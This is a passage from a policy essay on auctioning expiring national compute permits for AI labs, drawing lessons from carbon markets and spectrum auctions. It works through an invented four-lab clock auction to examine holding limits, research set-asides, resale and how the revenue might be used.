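Companies may resell RGGI allowances or keep them indefinitely. Power companies can stock up when allowances are cheap, which keeps prices steadier, and saving them does little harm because a tonne of carbon dioxide warms the climate about as much in one year as in the next. Compute permits, however, become more useful as algorithms improve. If algorithms improve tenfold in a year, a lab that saves a permit for 10²⁶ operations until next year can do with it what takes 10²⁷ operations now. Labs would have a strong reason to hoard permits and then use them all on one very large training run. Compute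 permits should therefore expire, even if the government allows resale.

### How Europe created too many allowances

The European carbon market opened in 2005 with too many allowances. Governments gave nearly all of them away, based largely on past emissions and companies' own forecasts. When the first verified emissions figures showed a surplus, the price collapsed. Companies couldn't carry those allowances over into 2008, so the allowances were almost worthless by the end of 2007. The recession that followed created another surplus, because factories that produced less also emitted less.

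The EU repaired the market slowly, by tightening the cap and creating the Market Stability Reserve. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU reinforces the stability and predictability of its carbon market* explains that the reserve withdraws allowances when too many are in circulation and releases some when they are scarce. The EU has also been cancelling any allowances the reserve holds above 400 million. The Brussels Times' *EU makes critical shift on surplus carbon allowances in landmark deal* (2026) reports that over 3 billion have been removed since 2023. Christoph reports that emissions under the scheme have fallen by about 47%, though cheaper renewable energy and other policies contributed to the fall.

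The rules are still changing. In April 2026 the European Commission proposed to stop the cancellations. EUROMETAL's *The EU has reached a provisional agreement on changes to the ETS* (2026) reports that negotiators agreed in October to raise the threshold to 700 million. Curierul Național's *Rezerva pentru stabilitatea pieței* (2026) describes a vote in the European Parliament on keeping more allowances in the reserve. CNA's *EU reforms carbon market under pressure from industry* (2026) reports that a separate reform would let companies receive free allowances for longer. By November, a leaked compromise included further concessions to industry, according to Euronews' *EU climate ambitions under threat as carbon market reform is softened* (2026).

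A government planning a compute cap could avoid the early mistake by not relying on the labs' forecasts of their needs and by setting a binding reserve price from the first sale. It could also publish a formula for adjusting the supply, as the EU did, so that bidders have less to guess. But the EU has kept rewriting its formula, and the labs would lobby at least as hard as the steelmakers have.

### Few bidders and large stakes

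Carbon auctions have run for years with little sign of serious trouble. RGGI's independent monitor found no material evidence of collusion in June 2026, and ESMA found no significant problem with the integrity of the European market. This is encouraging for the auction format, but carbon auctions, unlike the British 3G sale, have never been contests among a handful of giant rivals.

| | EU allowances, 2025 | RGGI, June 2026 | British 3G, 2000 |
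|---|---|---|---|
| Bidders per sale | 24 on average | 55 | 13 |
| Winners per sale | 18 on average | 46 | 5 |
| Revenue per sale | about €200 million | $642 million | £22.5 billion |
| Average payment per winner | about €11 million | $14 million | £4.5 billion |

Ten firms bought almost 90% of the allowances in the European auctions, but many of them are banks and traders that buy for others, and more than 10,000 installations need allowances. A common measure of concentration adds up the squares of the bidders' percentage shares. The bids in RGGI's June auction scored 523 on this measure. Five labs with equal shares would score 2,000, and five with unequal shares would score more.

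Many of RGGI's power companies compete to sell electricity in the same markets, but the largest accounts for only 17% of the expected demand for allowances, and a company that loses in the auction can buy from dozens of other holders. In Europe, the value of allowances traded in 2025 was €777 billion, 18 times what the auctions raised. Overbidding to shut down a competitor would therefore be pointless. If seven labs held nearly all the compute permits, a lab that lost at auction would have to ask its direct rivals to sell to it. Only spectrum auctions provide much evidence of how companies behave in that position.

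The active carbon market also explains why a single sealed round is enough for carbon auctions. Bidders can look up the going price beforehand, and the auction price is usually close to it. Bidders for 3G licences in March 2000 had no such price to look up, and neither would bidders in the first sale of compute permits. Some labs would have a better idea of a permit's value than others. *Quota Marketplace* (2026) describes an internal market in which Google's teams compete for several hundred thousand chips, so Google already knows roughly what one more chip is worth to it. A smaller lab without such a system would gain more from watching several rounds of bidding.

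## How might an auction among domestic labs run?

The example below uses a clock auction so that bidders can learn over several rounds. The country, labs and figures are made up.

The government lets labs run 2 million chips next year, counted in H100 equivalents, and divides this allowance into 100 units of 20,000 chips. It publishes the rules in September. In October the labs register, declare their partners and pay deposits. Bidding opens in November at a reserve price of $100 million per unit, or $5,000 per chip.

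A, B and C are established labs and D is an entrant. If p is the price per unit in hundreds of millions of dollars, A wants 60 − 10p units, B wants 50 − 10p, C wants 40 − 10p and D wants 20 − 10p. As the price rises, each lab gives up its least profitable uses first, dropping 2.5 units for every $25 million increase.

| Price per unit | A | B | C | D | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 50 | 40 | 30 | 10 | 130 |
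| $125 million | 47.5 | 37.5 | 27.5 | 7.5 | 120 |
| $150 million | 45 | 35 | 25 | 5 | 110 |
| $175 million | 42.5 | 32.5 | 22.5 | 2.5 | 100 |

The clock stops at $175 million per unit, or $8,750 per chip, where demand equals supply. Every lab pays that price, and the government collects $17.5 billion. In December it issues permits to each lab that has paid in full, and the permits expire a year later. If D's investors pulled out before paying, the other three labs would take its 2.5 units for about $167 million per unit, and a 10% deposit from D would more than cover the lost revenue.

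### The same sale with a holding limit

Now suppose the government worries about A's lead and caps each lab at 35 units. A and B both want more than that at the opening price, so each bids for 35.

| Price per unit | A | B | C | D | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 35 | 35 | 30 | 10 | 110 |
| $125 million | 35 | 35 | 27.5 | 7.5 | 105 |
| $150 million | 35 | 35 | 25 | 5 | 100 |

The clock stops one step earlier, at $150 million, and the state collects $15 billion. D gets 100,000 chips instead of 50,000.

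The limit also moves 7.5 units away from the lab that would pay most for them. With 35 units, A would pay $250 million for one more. With 42.5 it would pay only $175 million, so the units it loses are worth $212.5 million each to it on average. B, C and D get 2.5 units more each. The first of these are worth $175 million to them and the last $150 million, an average of $162.5 million. The bidders and the state together therefore lose

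7.5 × ($212.5 million − $162.5 million) = $375 million

The state bears all of this loss and more, since its revenue falls by $2.5 billion while the four labs together gain $2.125 billion. Even A is better off, because it saves $25 million on each of its 35 units, or $875 million, and gives up only $281 million of profit on the units it can't buy. A large lab might therefore be happy to have a holding limit even if it complains about it in public.

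Labs might also sue. Before Britain's 2018 spectrum sale, two phone companies challenged the regulator's holding limit in court, one arguing that it was too strict and the other that it was too loose. According to Myers, the regulator won, but the cases delayed the sale by about four months. That delay hardly matters for a twenty-year licence, but it would use up a third of a one-year compute permit. The government could fix the limit for several years at a time, so that labs would have less to challenge each autumn.

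### What the example leaves out

The labs in the example bid honestly, but A would profit from demand reduction. If the other three still bid honestly, A does best by asking for only 34 units. The price then stops at about $147 million, and A makes about $600 million more than in the original sale. A would therefore stay below 35 units even without a limit, so the limit would cost nothing. B and C have the same incentive to ask for less, so the price would probably be even lower.

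A might instead overbid to keep D out. D wants nothing once the price reaches $200 million, but A would have to buy 50 units to hold the price there. It would pay $25 million more for each of the 42.5 units it wanted anyway, and $200 million each for another 7.5 units worth an average of $137.5 million each to it. The net cost would be about $1.5 billion, so A would do this only if keeping D out for a single year were worth more than that. The 35-unit limit makes the tactic much harder. Even if A and B both bid up to their limits, total demand at $200 million would be only 90 units, so they would need C's help.

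The bids also don't reflect risk to outsiders. The limit moves 7.5 units from A to its rivals at a cost of $375 million, or $50 million per unit. If the expected harm from each unit is more than $50 million higher when A holds it than when its rivals do, the limit is worth having for that reason alone. If A is the most careful of the four labs, the limit makes the country poorer and less safe.

### What a unit allows

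A lab in the example can use its chips for any purpose, anywhere in the country, so every unit is the same. This makes bidding simple, and Bloomberg points out that interchangeable goods are also the easiest to trade. Chips are easier to treat as interchangeable than robots are. AI Futures Project notes that operations per second are a natural way to compare chips, but that it has found no similar measure for the robot permits in its own plan.

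A general permit gives the government no control over what the chips do. The government might prefer to sell separate permits for research and for serving customers, especially if its main fear is that AI will speed up its own development. The same post's best guess is that a tenfold cut in research compute would make such an intelligence explosion six times slower, with an 80% range of 3.5 to 8. But with separate permits, inspectors would have to check what each chip was doing, and each market would be smaller.

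When Google designed its internal market for chips, it considered a separate market for each type of chip at each site, but found that prices in such small markets fluctuated too much and that smaller sites kept about 3% fewer of their chips busy. According to *Quota Marketplace*, Google therefore runs one market per chip type for all its sites. As a result, in about 10% of cases a team has enough quota but can't find free chips where it needs them. A national permit would have a similar weakness, because it wouldn't stop every lab from building in the same region and overloading the local grid.

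Spectrum regulators learned to avoid narrow permits. American mobile licences in the 1980s required a particular analogue technology, until the FCC relaxed the rule and let companies switch to digital (Rosston and Skrzypacz, 2021, *Reclaiming Spectrum from Incumbents in Inefficiently Allocated Bands*). The Technology Policy Institute's *The Economics of Spectrum Allocation* reports that a panel of spectrum economists considered flexible use a more important reform than auctions.

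That is a good argument against permits for a particular chip or technology. It is a weaker argument against separating research from other uses, because a phone company that found a new use for its band could do little harm beyond interference, while a lab's new use for its chips might be what the government was worried about.

### One year or longer?

Long permits encourage investment. If a lab expects to stop running a chip when its permit ends, a cooling system that costs $2,500 per chip and saves $1,000 a year is worth buying with three years left on the permit, but not with two. American spectrum policy gives licence holders an "expectancy of renewal" partly for this reason. Rosston and Skrzypacz cite a 1985 paper in which Kwerel and Felker reasoned that, without this expectancy, companies would cut back or stop investing near the end of a term.

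The danger is smaller for compute. A phone company that loses its band may have masts and customers' handsets that no longer work properly, and no other licence may be a good substitute. A lab whose permit expires can buy an identical one at the next auction, so it has to worry about the price but not about finding a substitute. This suggests that compute permits don't need a promise of renewal, although that may not reassure a lab with several billion dollars of new chips.

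Renewal also makes rights very hard to take back. American television stations had held their channels for decades, mostly without paying the government for them, and hardly any had ever lost a licence at renewal. The FCC wanted some of their frequencies for mobile phones, but Rosston and Skrzypacz explain that forcing stations off the air would have led to legal and political fights. The FCC instead held a two-sided auction in 2016–17, paying 175 stations about $10 billion to give up their channels and reselling the frequencies for almost $20 billion. A government that led labs to expect renewal might have to buy back their permits to tighten the cap.

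As a compromise, Britain lets companies keep their mobile licences indefinitely but charges them an annual fee, based on market value, after the first twenty years or so. The regulator has to estimate that value, whereas a yearly compute auction would reveal the market value of the allowances directly.

Permits could last even less than a year. Google used to divide its chips among teams every three or six months, after long negotiations. Its internal market now does so about once a minute. Google has two pools of several hundred thousand chips. In the pool that uses the market, 93% of a popular type of chip was busy on average, compared with 75% in the pool with fixed shares. The teams in the two pools may have had different work to do, so the market may not explain the whole gap.

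Google's market mostly handles training jobs, which can stop and restart, but a lab with millions of customers can't switch off its service whenever the permit price jumps. Even Google found its prices needed some steadying, so it caps each team's bid at what the team could afford to keep paying for two hours. Google also owns the chips whichever team wins, whereas a lab that lost its permits would have its own chips sitting idle.

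One-year permits are a reasonable compromise, provided the government sells them well before the old ones expire. Otherwise a lab might learn in December that it had to stop a training run in January. The government could also sell part of the allowance on longer terms. If it sold 20 five-year units every year, 100 would always be in circulation, and it could shrink the cap by up to a fifth a year by selling fewer. But a newcomer could compete for only 20 units in any one year.

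### A share for public research

Universities and government laboratories might struggle to outbid AI companies, even for work that benefits everyone, such as checking the companies' safety claims. The government could reserve part of the allowance for them. The Technology Policy Institute's panel accepted that bids are a good measure of what something is worth to each bidder but may not reflect wider social benefits and national security, so officials have to make some allocation decisions themselves.

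Suppose the government keeps 10 of the 100 units for research, enough for 200,000 chips. The price of the other 90 rises to $200 million each. A gets 40, B gets 30, C gets 20, and D gets none. The government collects $18 billion, half a billion more than when it sold all 100, but the labs give up uses worth about $1.9 billion. That loss doesn't appear in the government's accounts, and the research has to be worth at least that much to justify the reservation.

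Withholding a share for research therefore unintentionally shuts out the entrant. If the 35-unit holding limit also applied, the price would be about $183 million and D would get 1.7 units. A government that wanted both public research and new labs would have to plan for them together.

Public bodies also tend to hold on to rights they don't need. The panel was pessimistic about getting government users, particularly the Department of Defense, to use less spectrum. Fees hadn't worked, because agencies expected their budgets to be cut if they showed they could manage with less. Moving such users later can still be worthwhile. Before an American sale in 2006, the government estimated that relocating its own users would cost about $2 billion. The sale raised over $13 billion, so the frequencies had probably been worth far more to phone companies than to the agencies for some time.

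FirstNet, the American network for emergency services, shows one way to waste less reserved capacity. In 2008 the FCC tried to sell a band of spectrum on condition that the buyer's network also serve police and firefighters. The only bid was $472 million, about a third of the reserve price. In 2012 Congress gave the band to a new public authority, FirstNet, along with up to $7 billion from other spectrum sales. In 2017 AT&T agreed to build the network. AT&T's ordinary customers can use the spare capacity, but emergency workers have priority.

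Labs could borrow unused research units on similar terms. If researchers used only six of the ten units, the other four would be worth roughly $750 million a year to the labs. The labs would have to use them for work that could stop at short notice.

The government could also give researchers money to bid with instead of reserving units. Ten units at $200 million each would cost $2 billion, which would go back to the treasury. The cost would be visible, and researchers who needed less could buy less, but the ministry could cut their budget in a bad year. Google does something similar with credits that its teams can spend on any chip at any site. Each business unit issues its own credits, but Google fixes the total value of each unit's credits, so a unit that issues too many only causes inflation among its own teams. A research council could similarly fix the total for public researchers and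 let universities divide it.

A university with a compute permit would still need chips to use it. The Trump administration's *2025 AI Action Plan* calls for partnerships with technology companies to give researchers more access to private computing through a programme called the National AI Research Resource. If compute were capped, that programme would need permits as well as chips.

### Resale

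Resale lets labs correct mistakes and adjust to events. Suppose C loses a large customer and the value of each unit to C falls by $50 million a year. If the labs can trade, C sells 3.75 units at about $162.5 million each, and each of the other three labs buys 1.25. Together, the four labs gain about $94 million over a full year, or half that if C loses the customer in June. Without resale, C would keep using chips that its rivals would pay more to use.

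Resale can also undo the government's other rules. Under the 35-unit limit, A would pay up to $250 million for one more unit, while the others value the last units they bought at only $150 million each. They would therefore sell to A, which would soon be back at 42.5 units unless the limit also covered later purchases. An entrant with reserved or discounted permits might also make more money by selling them to A than by training models. A ban on reselling those permits would prevent this, but an entrant that failed halfway through the year would then leave its chips idle.

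Nextel's history shows how far resale can concentrate a market. The FCC had issued thousands of small licences for radio dispatch services, such as taxi radios. Rosston and Skrzypacz report that Nextel bought the vast majority of them between 1987 and 1997 and used the frequencies for a national mobile phone network. This concentration benefited customers because it created a new competitor to the existing phone companies. In a compute market, a lab that bought up its rivals' permits would more likely remove a competitor.

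Nextel also had to deal with owners of particular licences, any of whom could hold out for a high price because no other licence filled the same gap. In Britain, Telefónica and Vodafone swapped frequencies after a 2021 auction to bring each company's holdings closer together. Labs wouldn't need to chase particular permits or swap them, because one compute permit is as good as another. But they would have difficulty finding enough sellers in a market with four participants.

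The government could run a small monthly auction where labs offered permits they no longer needed. It could also let banks and traders take part, which would make it easier to buy or sell at any time, but they might try to corner the market. The *2025 AI Action Plan* calls for a financial market for compute with spot trading (sales for immediate use) and forward trading (sales for a later date). Under a cap, a forward market would let a lab with one-year permits fix part of its costs for the following year.

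### What to do with $17.5 billion

This example shows the size of the incentive, discussed earlier, for a finance ministry to favour whichever cap earns the most. The state would earn the most by selling 75 units at $250 million each, for a total of $18.75 billion. If safety experts thought 50 units was the right number, the price would be $333 million and the state would collect $16.7 billion, so the ministry would gain about $2 billion by persuading them to loosen the cap. If the experts preferred 100 units, the ministry would gain by arguing for a tighter cap. This is a reason to keep the ministry out of the decision on the cap.

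A government can be judged on an auction's revenue even when it isn't trying to raise money. Britain's 4G auction in 2013 raised £1 billion less than forecast, and the press blamed ministers. Myers considers this unfair, since raising money wasn't an aim of the auction and independent bodies had designed it and made the forecast. A government could avoid some of this criticism by leaving permit revenue out of its budget until it had received the money.

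A dividend for citizens would be small at this scale. Divided among about 267 million American adults, $17.5 billion comes to roughly $65 each, compared with the $45,000 that Plan A imagines for 2032. The dividend could grow, though. Growiec and colleagues expect that once AI can do every kind of work, hardware will be the scarce input and nearly all income will go to its owners. Permit revenue would then keep up with the economy, while revenue from a tax on AI services would shrink as a share of it.

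A more obvious use for some of the money is inspections, which Christoph would fund this way. In the example, 1% of the revenue would provide $175 million a year. A fixed sum would be safer than a percentage, because permit prices would fall in a slump, when labs short of cash would have more reason to cheat and inspectors would have the most work.

The government could also ask for services instead of cash. Britain has sometimes required a winner in its spectrum sales to extend its network to remote areas. Myers thinks politicians like this because it needs no public spending and the cost, in the form of lower bids, is hard to see. If every lab in the example had to spend $10 million per unit on safety research, the price would fall from $175 million to $165 million. The labs would pay the same in total, but $1 billion of it would go to research that the labs chose instead of to the state.

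A government that wants particular research would probably do better to collect the cash and pay for the work openly, because the lab that most wants permits may not be the best at safety research. Separate deals are also risky. In 2020 all four British phone companies agreed with the government to improve rural coverage, partly with public money. As the companies had expected, the regulator then dropped the coverage duties from its next sale and switched to an auction format they much preferred. Labs could similarly offer ministers a well-publicised safety fund in exchange for auction rules that kept permit prices down.
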